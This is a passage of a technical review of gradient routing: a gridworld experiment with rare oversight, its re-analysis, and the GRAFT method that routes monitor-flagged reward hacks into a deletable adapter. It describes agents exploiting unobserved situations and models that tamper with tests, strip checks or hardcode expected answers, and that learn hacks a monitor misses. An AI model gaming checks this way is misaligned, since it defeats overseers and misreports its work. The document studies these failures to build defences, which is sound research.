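Gradient routing also needs no labels after training. A network with DEMix layers needs an expert selected for each new text, whereas a network trained with gradient routing runs as a whole, except for any parts developers have deleted. Developers can route learning to any set of neurons or parameters, not only to a separate expert.

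### Choices that affect what survives deletion

The 2025 agenda recommends masking parameters instead of activations. In the two-unit network, earlier layers normally receive a signal of size 1, half through A and half through B. Masking B's activation blocks B's half, so the earlier layers train as though B did not respond to them. Masking B's parameters leaves the signal at 1.

Shilov and colleagues compared parameter masks with activation masks for removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Parameter masks gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge. They covered every layer, while the activation masks followed the original design and covered only some. The model with activation masks finished training with about the same losses as a model trained on filtered data had after 20% of its training.

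Developers can also add a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the output of one part. The network sets the gate during training, and developers set it by hand afterwards. Deleting a part that has always been active can disrupt the rest of the network, which has never worked without it. If the gate was sometimes near 0 in training, setting it to 0 should disrupt the network less.

But gates can interfere with absorption. If A's gate is at 0.1 on an unlabelled example, A contributes 0.18 instead of 1.8. The error is then 1.82, so B learns nearly as much as it would if A were switched off completely. To preserve absorption, the gate has to stay open on the unlabelled bad cases that the developers cannot identify.

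A more direct way to prepare for deletion is to train now and then with the removable part switched off. Shilov and colleagues do this on data that they are confident the network should learn from, which made up 25% of the wanted data in one experiment and 10% in another. Their full procedure treats three groups of data differently:

| Data | Parts active in the forward pass | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
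| Labelled as unwanted | Both | Removable part only |
| Unlabelled | Both | Both |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | Part to be kept | Part to be kept |

Ward and colleagues use similar updates in reinforcement learning and call them anchor updates. Without them, training never directly optimizes the network developers will use. But these updates remove the protection absorption provides. If the environment used for anchor updates rewards cheating, the part developers intend to keep can learn to cheat by itself. It will then produce more cheating for later updates to reinforce.

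Retraining the network after deleting part of it carries a similar risk. A little retraining may restore performance, but Cloud and colleagues warn that if the developers removed a disposition rather than a skill, retraining could change the agent's disposition again. They suggest either not retraining or retraining only on data with high-quality labels.

The removable part also has to be large enough for what it is meant to learn, and the division should suit how the network tends to learn. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits and wanted half of the compressed code to represent 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9. Routing alone did not produce a useful division, because the two groups of digits share features such as curves and strokes. The researchers also had to add a penalty that kept the activations small. They found the results sensitive to the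 choice of data, region and mask weights, and recommend running small trials to choose masks for each problem.

Ward and colleagues had less freedom in these choices because they started from a language model that had already learned most of its concepts. For such cases, the 2025 agenda had suggested sending further learning to an added module. Ward and colleagues took a similar approach, freezing the original model and adding two sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. This can localize what the model learns afterward, but not any unwanted tendency it already had.

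### A region for each part of the reward

The agenda's proposal for reinforcement learning applies the same idea to motivations. It assumes that the true reward is a sum of terms, such as one for helpfulness, one for honesty and one for harmlessness. Developers observe each term only some of the time, and whether they observe it can depend on what the agent does. Each term then updates its own region of the network. In the notation used earlier for REINFORCE, the rule would be:

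$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{k} m_k \odot \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t^{(k)} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first sum covers the reward terms that developers observed in the episode. G_t^(k) is the return from term k alone, and m_k is a mask with a 1 for each parameter in that term's region and a 0 for every other. The symbol ⊙ means the mask multiplies the gradient entry by entry. If all the masks contained only 1s, this would be ordinary training on the sum of the observed terms.

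The agenda proposes placing different motivations in different parts of the policy network, so that developers can steer the agent by strengthening, weakening or deleting them. It reports no experiments with this idea. The proposal also goes beyond the gridworld test, which used labels rather than separate reward terms to direct learning.

Separating the updates may not be enough to separate the motivations. Suppose that on the grid, one term rewards any finish and another penalizes ghosts under oversight. The region trained by the first term learns to approach ghosts and the region trained by the second learns to avoid them, so the two regions push in opposite directions near a ghost under oversight. Two questions in the agenda are whether this kind of training settles into a stable state and whether that state is always the same. The second region might also learn to avoid ghosts only under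 oversight, and then strengthening it would not help the network avoid ghosts without oversight.

The agenda also suggests choosing a region by what it already does. For example, researchers could find the part of a language model that reasons about people, then prevent reinforcement learning on maths problems from changing it. The maths training would then be less likely to teach the model to exploit the people who grade its answers. This depends on finding that part reliably, which is difficult in ordinary networks.

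A more immediate project in the agenda is to let a language model learn reward hacking in a removable region and then delete that region. If the region learned a general tendency to hack rewards, deleting it might also prevent hacking in situations that training didn't cover. Ward and colleagues later tested a similar approach, using a monitor's flags instead of separate reward terms.

The agenda describes supervising a network's internals as cruder than training its behaviour, and it lists two ways the whole approach could fail. A structure that made a network safer might make it fit its training data so poorly that nobody would use it, or the properties developers can build in might not help with safety. The agenda also expresses hesitation about recommending much investment in the more speculative uses until researchers have tested the basic method further.

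## The gridworld test with rare oversight

Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on an agent's goals in the five-by-five grid with the diamond and the ghost. They let the agent learn to visit both squares, then tried to steer it to the diamond alone. The hard cases were grids where the supervisor could not see the ghost's type and the agent knew it.

### Two experts and a gate

At the start of each episode, the training program puts the agent, the diamond and the ghost on random squares. The agent's input shows where everything is and which of the two end squares, if any, are under oversight. At an oversight level of 4%, about 92% of grids have neither end square under oversight.

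The policy network begins with two smaller networks, the diamond expert and the ghost expert, which both receive the whole input. A third network, the gate, receives the same input and produces a number Γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much each expert contributes:

$$\text{output}(s) = \Gamma(s)\,E_D(s) + \big(1-\Gamma(s)\big)\,E_G(s)$$

Here s is the input, and E_D and E_G are the outputs of the diamond and ghost experts. A final layer turns the mixture into probabilities for the four directions.

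The agent earns +1 for reaching either end square and 0 otherwise, so it has no incentive to treat a ghost under oversight differently from any other ghost. The supervisor's labels affect only which parts of the network learn:

- When the agent reaches a diamond under oversight, the update changes the diamond expert but not the ghost expert.
- When it reaches a ghost under oversight, the update changes the ghost expert but not the diamond expert.
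- When it finishes outside oversight, the update changes both experts and the gate.

In labelled episodes, the gate learns from an extra penalty, the gate loss, instead of from the reward signal. This penalty is meant to make the gate favour the diamond expert in episodes that end at a diamond and the ghost expert in episodes that end at a ghost. The formula printed in the paper would push the gate the other way, so it is probably a misprint. The final layer learns from every episode.

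After training, the developers set Γ to 1 everywhere, which removes the ghost expert's contribution. Setting Γ to 0 steers the agent towards ghosts.

Training ran for 20,000 updates on 512 copies of the environment, or about 328 million steps. The paper is inconsistent about some details needed to repeat the experiment. According to the main text, training used PPO, a more complex algorithm related to REINFORCE, and limited episodes to 256 steps. According to the appendix, it used REINFORCE with a baseline and collected 32 steps at a time.

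### What happens to unlabelled episodes

At 4% oversight, about 96% of finished episodes have no label and update both experts, so they could teach the diamond expert to go to ghosts as well. The gate limits this because it scales each expert's training signal along with its output. Suppose labelled episodes have taught the gate to give the diamond expert a weight of 0.1 when the agent is close to a ghost. If an unlabelled episode then ends at a ghost, the ghost expert receives nine times as much of the signal as the diamond expert. The ghost expert gets better at reaching ghosts, and later episodes widen the difference. This is a form of absorption that starts from the gate's unequal weights.

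It works only if the gate also identifies ghosts outside oversight, and the labels do not guarantee that. Every labelled episode ends on a square under oversight, and at an oversight level of 4% the other end square is usually not under oversight. A gate could therefore pick the expert for whichever square is under oversight, regardless of where the agent is heading. That rule would fit about 96% of the labelled episodes, but it would not determine a choice in the 92% of grids where neither square is under oversight. The gate thus has the same problem as an agent trained on sparse feedback, because more than one rule fits its labels.

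The gate probably learned more than this shortcut, because steering also worked on ghosts outside oversight. But the design didn't rule the shortcut out, and a larger network or a more conspicuous flag might have made it easier to learn.

### Three agents for comparison

Cloud and colleagues compared the steered agent with three others, each with a single expert and no gate. This gave them the same structure as the steered agent once the ghost expert was out of use. They differed from it in their rewards and in the episodes they learned from:

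| | Gradient routing | Naive training | Data filtering | Oracle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, under oversight | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ghost, under oversight | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Diamond, outside oversight | +1 | +1 | Left out | +1 |
| Ghost, outside oversight | +1 | +1 | Left out | −1 |
| Neither square reached | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes used | All | All | All with a known outcome | A random share |

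Naive training uses the default-signal rule described earlier, and data filtering uses the no-signal rule. Oracle filtering uses information that the problem normally withholds. In a random share of episodes equal to the oversight level, it has access to the true type of every end square. It shows what the same amount of labelling could achieve if labels did not depend on anything the agent could see.

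### Results in the hardest grids

The main test used 100 random grids in which the ghost was outside oversight and nearer than the diamond. The naively trained agent eventually learned nearly the best behaviour for its reward, which in such grids meant going to the ghost. The steered agent reached the diamond 70% of the time after training with 4% oversight. Cloud and colleagues also report that the method produces steerable agents when only 1% of the training data is labelled.

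To judge the 70% figure, it helps to know how an agent would do if it always took a shortest path to the diamond and ignored ghosts completely. If the agent, diamond and ghost start on three different squares, there are 25 × 24 × 23 possible placements:

| Placement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All placements | 13,800 | 100% |
| Ghost nearer than the diamond | 5,856 | 42.4% |
| Ghost on the agent's path to the diamond | 1,400 | 10.1% |
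| Ghost on the only shortest path | 200 | 1.4% |

The third row follows from the length of the path. A diamond D steps away has D − 1 squares before it on the path, and D averages 3⅓, so the ghost is on one of those squares with an average probability of 2⅓ ÷ 23. A ghost on the path is always nearer than the diamond, so an agent that ignored ghosts would step on the ghost in 1,400 of the 5,856 grids where the ghost is nearer, or about 24%, and reach the diamond in the other 76%. The steered agent's 70% is close to that, which suggests that most of its failures came from ghosts that were in the way rather than from a remaining tendency to seek them out.

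At 10% oversight, oracle filtering needed three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing. Oracle filtering discards nine in ten episodes, while the routed agent learns to navigate from all of them. Given enough steps, though, oracle filtering ended with an average true return about 0.2 higher than gradient routing's.

Cloud and colleagues explain that the steered agent almost never heads for a ghost but will walk onto one that lies on its shortest path to the diamond. The numbers fit this explanation well. Stepping on a ghost lowers the return from about +1 to about −1, and an agent that ignored ghosts would step on one in 10.1% of all grids. This lowers its average return by 0.20 before discounting and 0.18 after, which is roughly the whole gap.

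In six out of seven of these grids, another path to the diamond is just as short and avoids the ghost. The steered agent doesn't look for one because stepping on a ghost always earned +1 in training, so neither expert learned that ghosts are bad. Removing the ghost expert made the agent indifferent to ghosts rather than attracted to them, but the developers wanted it to avoid them.

Setting the gate to 1 also gives the diamond expert control near ghosts, where it may have had little influence during training. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining part of a network is not guaranteed to behave sensibly in such situations, though it mostly did in a five-by-five grid. Further training on the labelled episodes, with an added penalty for ghosts, might teach the agent to go around them, but it could also teach it to go around only the ghosts under oversight.

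The paper claims that gradient routing is five times as data-efficient as data filtering, because the routed agent at 4% oversight did about as well as a filtering baseline at 20%. It is unclear which baseline this was. The main text calls it data filtering but describes training on a random sample of episodes with full oversight, which the appendix calls oracle filtering. However, the appendix also says that the main text does not include oracle filtering. If the baseline was oracle filtering, the factor of five probably depends on how long the agents trained, since oracle filtering eventually overtook gradient routing at 10% oversight.

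### Why filtering failed

Policies trained with data filtering did not learn to go to the diamond in all cases when the oversight level was below 40%, even with very long training. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that the episodes left after filtering are not a random sample, so training on them is not guaranteed to produce the best policy.

The problem is easiest to see in a grid where neither end square is under oversight. If the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost there, the program drops the episode; otherwise, it keeps the episode and gives a reward of 0. The agent never receives a positive reward in these grids, so it can learn how to behave in them only by generalizing from other grids. They make up 36% of all grids at 40% oversight and 81% at 10% oversight.

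Among the methods compared, data filtering comes closest to testing goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because it stays within the limits on oversight and uses only correct rewards. But an agent that reached the diamond too rarely did not necessarily have the wrong goal. In grids without oversight, it might have gone to ghosts, or it might never have learned to finish reliably, which would be a failure of skill. Separately measuring how often it reached ghosts would help distinguish these explanations.

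Naive training, by contrast, failed because its reward was wrong. The ghost is nearer in 42.4% of placements, so at 10% oversight about 38% of grids have a nearer, unobserved ghost. Most of the advantage that Cloud and colleagues show over naive training arises because the reward is misspecified.

### Routing and gating each fail alone

Cloud and colleagues also trained versions of their agent without some of its parts. When they removed the routing but kept the gate, the experts did not reliably specialize. When they kept the routing but fixed the gate at 0.5, the experts began to specialize early in training, but on average this specialization faded.

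The fading would be expected if unlabelled episodes undo the effect of labelled ones. With the gate fixed at 0.5, every unlabelled episode sends an equally strong signal to both experts. At low oversight levels these episodes far outnumber the labelled ones, so the diamond expert is often trained to reach ghosts.

The paper explains that the gate needs routing because it often picks the wrong expert early in training. In labelled episodes, routing keeps those mistakes from disrupting the experts' training. Cloud and colleagues compare this to teacher forcing, in which a model training on sequences such as sentences receives the correct previous word instead of its own prediction. With teacher forcing, the model gets different inputs in training and in use. Routing avoids this problem because it changes only the backward pass.

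The successful method was therefore a combination of routing, a gate and a penalty that trained the gate to use the labels. Its success is weaker evidence for routing alone, especially in networks without a gate. The structure of the network also made separation easier. Each expert processes the grid separately and can compute its own route, so the two need to share very little. The diamond and the ghost are interchangeable apart from the reward developers want to attach to them, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that real problems lack this symmetry. If good and bad behaviour relied on the same skills, each expert might have to learn those skills separately, or one expert might depend on the other.

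### Stopping before the agent exploits the gaps

Early stopping, a simpler method, may do nearly as well on this grid. This standard technique ends training when results on held-out data stop improving and keeps the best version so far. *Interpreting Gradient Routing’s Scalable Oversight Experiment*, an April 2026 LessWrong forum post, repeats the experiment with a modified copy of the original code. In these runs, the naively trained agent's true return rose at first, then fell as the agent learned to exploit unobserved ghosts, so the post tests early stopping.

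At 1% oversight, about half of the supervised episodes were held out from training and used to decide when to stop naive training. Across eight random seeds, naive training with early stopping did only a little worse than gradient routing. It is therefore reasonable to criticize the original comparison, which always continued naive training long after its best point.

It is less clear what the held-out episodes can reveal, because they are also under oversight. An agent that has learned to avoid only observed ghosts will have a perfect record on them. If the held-out score reflects only episodes that end under oversight, it cannot fall when the agent starts visiting unobserved ghosts. Early stopping could then work only if the score stopped improving and training ended before the agent learned to exploit the gaps in oversight.

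Developers could learn more from the held-out episodes if they can replay the same grids. Suppose the agent once finished at a diamond under oversight. At an oversight level of 1%, the ghost in that grid is almost certainly outside oversight. If a later version of the agent finishes on the other square, the developers can infer that it went to the ghost, even though they can't see the square's type. The replay therefore tests the behaviour they are worried about. This works only if each end square has its own flag, as in the original experiment. The post describes a single flag for the whole episode, and in that case a replay would show only how the agent behaves when it knows it is under oversight. Either way, few real tasks have exactly two possible outcomes, one of which developers have already identified.

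The early good phase in naive training also needs explaining. The earlier calculation showed that at 1% oversight, even an agent that ignored the flags would do best to take any ghost that was nearer, so the early peak must come from how this network learns on its way to a worse policy. Another network might not have such a peak, or might pass through it too quickly to catch.

Early stopping also needs settings, which the re-analysts chose by hand for the eight runs: a minimum of 1,500 steps, a wait of 500 steps without improvement, and a tolerance of 0.04. They argue that a few pilot runs would be enough to choose these, because the decline is easy to see. But they see it in the true return, which includes unobserved ghosts and which developers with sparse feedback could not measure.

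The re-analysts partly answered this concern by running the method at a range of oversight levels with randomly chosen settings, without picking the best. Performance was unstable when oversight was very rare and became steadier as oversight increased, a pattern also seen with gradient routing. The settings still came from ranges that presuppose an early stop, with minimums between 500 and 5,000 steps. The figures for the other methods are approximate because the re-analysts read them off a graph in the original paper.

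The post is open about several differences between the methods:

- Early stopping assumes that the held-out episodes are representative of the situations where the agent will be tested, which is hard to ensure in more complex tasks.
- Holding out labels leaves fewer for training, and the result then depends more on which few episodes happened to be under oversight.
- At some oversight levels, gradient routing reaches a substantially higher return than naive training does at any point, so stopping at the right moment cannot close the gap.
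- The resulting policies are probably different inside, because only gradient routing tries to put the unwanted behaviour in a known place.

The most serious limitation of early stopping is that it requires representative episodes. The experiment studies an agent that behaves differently outside oversight, so supervised episodes are unrepresentative in the respect that matters most. Early stopping shows that the grid is an easier problem than the original baselines suggested, but it does little for an agent that learns to exploit gaps in oversight early, or at the same time as it learns the skills its developers want.

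### What kind of problem the grid represents

Cloud and colleagues present the experiment as a model of scalable oversight, which they define as making effective use of limited labels to obtain a capable policy. The re-analysts consider it closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning. They argue that gradient routing doesn't help a supervisor judge harder work, as debate and recursive reward modelling are meant to do. Gradient routing also relies on a small number of fully reliable labels, whereas weak-to-strong generalization uses imperfect labels for the stronger model, so the re-analysts think it would be a mistake to compare the methods directly.

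Cloud and colleagues' use of the term has a precedent in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Current usage is also broad. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applies the term to the whole problem of aligning models that are smarter than people. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a scheme in which a lie detector flags suspicious responses while training data is being labelled.

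"Semi-supervised reinforcement learning" isn't an exact fit either. In Finn and colleagues' definition, the environment determines whether the agent can observe its reward, but on the grid, the agent's choice of square can determine whether the supervisor learns the outcome. Naive training also gives unsupervised episodes a misleading reward instead of none. The re-analysis acknowledges the difference and describes the grid as semi-supervised learning with an agent that can take advantage of missing oversight. That description seems the most accurate, and the agent's ability to take advantage of missing oversight connects the experiment to goal misgeneralization.

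The choice of term matters mostly for what a good result on the grid implies. The supervisor there never misjudges a ghost under oversight. A good result is therefore evidence about how far a few reliable labels can go, but not about where developers would get such labels for work that nobody can judge. Gradient routing could use labels from a debate or, as the re-analysts suggest, from a weaker model, but those labels would contain mistakes that the grid does not include.

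The term also affects which alternatives belong in the comparison. The re-analysts suggest training a reward model on the supervised episodes, or penalizing the agent when its actions depend on the oversight flag, but they tested neither. A reward model that could not see the flags could be a strong alternative on this grid. An agent trained on its scores would also learn to walk around ghosts in its way, which the steered agent did not learn to do.

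## Language models trained by reinforcement with an imperfect monitor

In the gridworld, every label the supervisor gave was correct, and the network had two experts and a gate built for the task. Language models, by contrast, have already learned most of their skills in one undivided network, and their monitors tend to miss the same kinds of misbehaviour every time. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published a version of gradient routing for these conditions, called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning).

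In all their reinforcement learning experiments, the reward reinforces both the intended task and some form of cheating. The monitor flags some kinds of cheating but never others, and the model can learn which are which. Ordinary training leads to frequent cheating, while penalizing flagged responses leads to frequent cheating of the unflagged kinds.

### How GRAFT trains a model

The developers add two sets of neurons to each layer of the frozen model, a retain adapter that they will keep and a forget adapter that they will delete. In Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and together the adapters add about 0.7% to the model's size. Both adapters output zero at first, so adding them doesn't change the model's behaviour.

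Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of REINFORCE. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Each training step has five parts:

1. With both adapters on, the model responds to prompts from the target environment, and the environment assigns rewards.
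2. The monitor flags some of the responses, without changing their rewards.
3. Unflagged responses update both adapters.
4. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual weight.
5. With the forget adapter off, the model responds to prompts from a separate "anchor" environment. These responses update only the retain adapter.

After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

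Flagged responses get double weight because each trains one adapter instead of two. Without the double weight, the model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, so the monitor would act as a weak penalty.

GRAFT also calculates advantages using the average reward of only the unflagged responses. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, with four flagged hacks that earn 1, two honest solutions that earn 1 and two honest failures that earn 0. The average reward over all eight is 0.75, so each honest solution would have an advantage of 0.25 and each failure −0.75, before dividing by the standard deviation. The retain adapter learns only from the four honest attempts. Their advantages would sum to −1, so training would on balance discourage them, and Ward and colleagues found that this made the model less stable once the forget adapter was off. Averaging over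 only the unflagged responses gives 0.5, so each solution has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure −0.5, which sum to zero over the four attempts.

For the retain adapter, this is almost the same as screening, a simpler method that leaves flagged responses out of training. But GRAFT's forget adapter still learns from flagged responses, and it stays on while the model writes and learns from unflagged ones. Apart from the effect of the anchor updates, any advantage over screening must come from the forget adapter.

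The type of adapter also matters. LoRA, a common type, learns an adjustment to the model's existing weight matrices. Two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add together, so an unflagged response tends to change both in the same way, making them more alike. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well than added neurons did.

### An arithmetic game with an editable test

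The largest reinforcement learning test uses an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a few numbers and has to reach a target using each number exactly once. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, it can answer 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It earns the reward if the returned solution passes the returned test, so it can also earn the reward by tampering with either file.

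The three main types of hack are replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check on how the numbers are used, and substituting an easier problem. Ward and colleagues' monitor detected every hack of the first type and none of the others.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned these hacks. They then added an earlier step in which models imitated about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained hacks. With this step, several models that had not learned to hack before did so, and one ended up hacking on 96% of problems. Ward and colleagues prepared Qwen3-8B in the same way. Before their own training began, it hacked on 4.7% of problems, using all three types of hack.

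GRAFT had eight runs with different random seeds, and each alternative had three. With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test on most problems. Training also collapsed in two of the three runs, and the model became much worse at the arithmetic than at the start. Penalizing flagged responses eliminated the detected hack, but on about 26% of problems the model learned to remove the check on the numbers instead. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

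A developer who trusted the monitor could easily have missed this. Ward and colleagues scored the trained models by reward minus twice the rate of detected hacks, using only information such a developer would have. Excluding GRAFT, the best-scoring model was trained with the penalty and hacked on 28% of problems.

With both adapters on, the GRAFT-trained model replaced the test on up to 38% of problems. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all types to an average of 1.6%, less than before training. In a version of the game that made hacking impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, roughly as many as with the best alternatives. An appendix to the paper reports task performance of 79.2% against 60.2%, so the 16-point and 19-point gains may come from different evaluations.

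Two control experiments help explain the result. In one, every response updated both adapters, and the researchers still deleted the forget adapter at the end. This model was as good at the arithmetic but hacked on about 22% of problems, so deleting some of the new neurons is not enough without routing. In the other, the model trained only on the anchor environment, a set of LeetCode programming problems. It did not learn to hack but improved only slightly at the arithmetic, so most of GRAFT's gain in arithmetic came from training in the environment that rewarded cheating.

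Ward and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting and preventative steering, which pushes a model's internal activations towards an unwanted trait only during training. Both methods reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the resulting models solved fewer problems than those trained with GRAFT. The comparison with inoculation prompting is slightly uneven because the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, penalties and steering, but not for inoculation.

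GRAFT's lead also depended on every problem being hackable. When only half were hackable, all the methods performed about equally well on the arithmetic, and inoculation prompting prevented hacking as well as GRAFT did. A model that cheats whenever it can will still practise the real task if it has to solve some of the problems to earn the reward.

Penalties failed in this test because the monitor was deliberately limited. Every hack in the game changes either the test or the numbers and target in the solution file, all of which the model should leave alone, so a simple check for such changes catches every hack. Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties based on this check brought hacking below 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model while its honest performance kept improving. Removing the hacks from the solutions the model was first trained to imitate worked better, keeping hacking near zero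 throughout reinforcement learning.

### Did the forget adapter learn more than one trick?

The forget adapter could have learned just to replace the test in this game, or learned a broader tendency to cheat. Ward and colleagues looked for the broader tendency in two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, which they had adapted to the same two-file format.

| Qwen3-8B | Hacking, HumanEval | Hacking, LeetCode | Task score, HumanEval | Task score, LeetCode |
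|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| After GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% | 67.0% | 27.2% |
| After GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 31.3% |

Most of the extra hacking on LeetCode consisted of writing the visible test's expected answer directly into the solution. This is impossible in the arithmetic game, so the forget adapter had learned something that also encouraged a new kind of cheating. Deleting the adapter removed the new kind too. This is the study's best evidence that the adapter contained something like a motivation, meaning processing that determines which of the available behaviours the model chooses.

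But that motivation was closely tied to the format of the prompts. The researchers also tried five formats that differed more from the training prompts, and the extra cheating persisted in only one, where the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the model's cheating rate with both adapters on was within about 2 percentage points of its original rate, and deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter seems to have added more to the model's useful skill there than to its tendency to cheat.

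The LeetCode problems used for anchoring could also have raised the model's later LeetCode score. The model trained only on the anchor environment scored 75.1% on HumanEval and 46.4% on LeetCode, both higher than GRAFT's model.

### What colour is a banana?

Ward and colleagues tested more varied conditions on SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions about objects and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also earns 0.1 for each of four emphatic words it uses, such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detects every one of these words except "indeed".

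| Response to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Flagged? | Adapters updated by GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | Forget only |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | Both |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | Forget only |

The researchers used a penalty of 10 here for comparison. It lowers the reward for "actually yellow" from 1.1 to −8.9 but leaves "indeed yellow" at 1.1, the highest reward among these four responses. The penalized model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

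GRAFT's update rule does not prevent this by itself. If these four responses formed a group, the two unflagged ones would have an average reward of 1.05. Before division by the standard deviation, "indeed yellow" would have an advantage of 0.05 and the plain answer −0.05, so the update would push the retain adapter slightly towards "indeed". For the deployed model to avoid "indeed", what the forget adapter has learned from "actually" must make such updates fewer or less effective.

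Across the six environments, models trained with GRAFT learned to cheat, but they did not learn to prefer undetected forms of cheating. Models trained with penalties or screening cheated almost entirely in undetected ways, and models trained without routing learned both detected and undetected forms. After the forget adapter was deleted, the GRAFT models cheated less than those trained by any other method and still did the intended tasks better than before training.

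The other tasks included repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting a list and naming the country a city is in. In every environment, half of the prompts offered no reward for cheating, and the model could recognize these prompts by some feature they had.

These results are a less pure test of routing than the arithmetic game because the monitor affected some of the rewards. It was hard to find a separate anchor environment that was relevant but easy enough for such a weak model, so the anchor updates used the same tasks, with a penalty of 2 for flagged responses. Anchor responses made up 128 of the 640 responses in each training step, which gave the retain adapter some opportunity to learn what the monitor missed.

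Ward and colleagues partly dealt with this by also using as anchors the prompts that offered no reward for cheating. GRAFT then produced models that did not cheat after deletion, even with 16 ordinary responses for every anchor response. Penalties failed to eliminate cheating in five of the six environments, even when anchors made up half the training. However, the anchors alone may have caused some of the models' improvement on the intended tasks in this version.

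The effect of leaving out anchor updates varied widely between environments. In the arithmetic game, it made no significant difference. The model hacked on 0.4% of problems, and its task performance was 77.8%, against 79.2% with anchors. In two of the toy environments, performance fell almost to zero, and in a third it fell below that of the original model. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make anchors necessary in the arithmetic game too.

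### Weaker monitors and failed runs

The monitors in these experiments caught every hack of the kinds they could recognize. The researchers also tested monitors that flagged only 50%, 25% or 10% of those hacks, chosen at random, and still missed all the other kinds. GRAFT led to less cheating than a fixed penalty of 2 at all three rates, and often reduced it considerably even at 10%. But the models trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than those trained with the penalty.

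The kinds of cheating a monitor detects may matter more than the number of instances it catches. Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable kinds. GRAFT still reduced cheating to about zero in two of the question-answering environments, but in the addition environment the model cheated about 60% of the time after deletion. At the start of training, roughly four in five instances of cheating in that environment were of the kind the original monitor caught, so the swap probably left most of them unflagged.

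This affects how to interpret the main results, because the researchers had set up the toy environments so that ordinary training led mostly to detectable cheating. They did not choose the split based on how well GRAFT performed. Still, a monitor that detects the cheating a model most readily learns is a favourable case, and developers cannot check whether they have such a monitor without knowing what it misses.

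GRAFT can also fail because it leaves the reward unchanged. In the sorting environment, the model could cheat by copying the unsorted list. In one version, the prompts where copying earned no reward differed only subtly from the others, and the model tried to cheat on every prompt, so it produced no sorted lists for training to reinforce. Penalties did slightly better because they encouraged the model to try something else. This failure did not occur in the arithmetic game because the model with both adapters on never began cheating on every problem.

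Honest, unflagged responses train both adapters, so some of the skill they teach may end up in the forget adapter, which the developers then delete. This may be another reason GRAFT often produced models that were worse at the intended task than models trained with penalties.

GRAFT usually took about as many training steps as ordinary reinforcement learning. In some toy environments, though, the deployed model's cheating declined only after the reward had stopped rising, so developers who ended training as soon as the reward leveled off would have stopped too early.

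### Why undetected hacks mostly stay out of the retain adapter

Inoculation makes each update smaller, and absorption gives the forget adapter a larger share of it. Ward and colleagues also propose a third mechanism, preempted exploration, in which the model learns a detected hack first and so has little incentive to try others.

Preempted exploration is the explanation that best fits the arithmetic game. The model learned to replace the test, and the two undetectable types of hack never became common, even with both adapters on. The retain adapter therefore received few updates from undetected hacks, so the main result provides little evidence of how well it would have resisted them.

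Part of the proposed explanation is that an undetected hack has a smaller advantage when the model is already earning high rewards from detected ones. GRAFT works against this by averaging over only the unflagged attempts. Suppose that out of 16 attempts at a problem, 12 are flagged hacks, one is an undetected hack and one is an honest solution, all earning 1, while two are failures that earn 0. The undetected hack's advantage is 0.125 when compared with the average of all 16 attempts, but 0.5 when compared with the average of the four unflagged ones. The protection must then come mainly from how rarely the model tries undetected hacks, and it would be weak if the model found them more easily than detected ones.

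Preempted exploration cannot explain the results from the toy environments in which the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. It also cannot explain the results of Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment, because the training examples there were fixed in advance. Explaining these results requires inoculation, absorption or both.

A simplified calculation shows how these two could work. Suppose an undetected hack starts with a probability of 1% and training continues until it reaches 99%. Each adapter adds to the hack's log-odds, which the logistic function converts to a probability. Learning from flagged hacks may already have raised the probability through the forget adapter. Unflagged hacks then supply the rest of the increase, and the deployed model keeps only what the retain adapter has added.

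| Probability of the undetected hack after learning from flagged hacks | After deletion, if the adapters share the remaining learning equally | After deletion, if the forget adapter takes three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no carry-over) | 50% | 9% |
| 30% | 13% | 4% |
| 95% | 2% | 1.5% |

The difference between the rows is the effect of inoculation, and the difference between the columns is the effect of absorption. If the forget adapter generalizes almost completely from detected to undetected hacks, inoculation is enough and absorption adds little. Absorption matters most when generalization is partial. Without inoculation or absorption, the model would still cheat half the time after the forget adapter was deleted.

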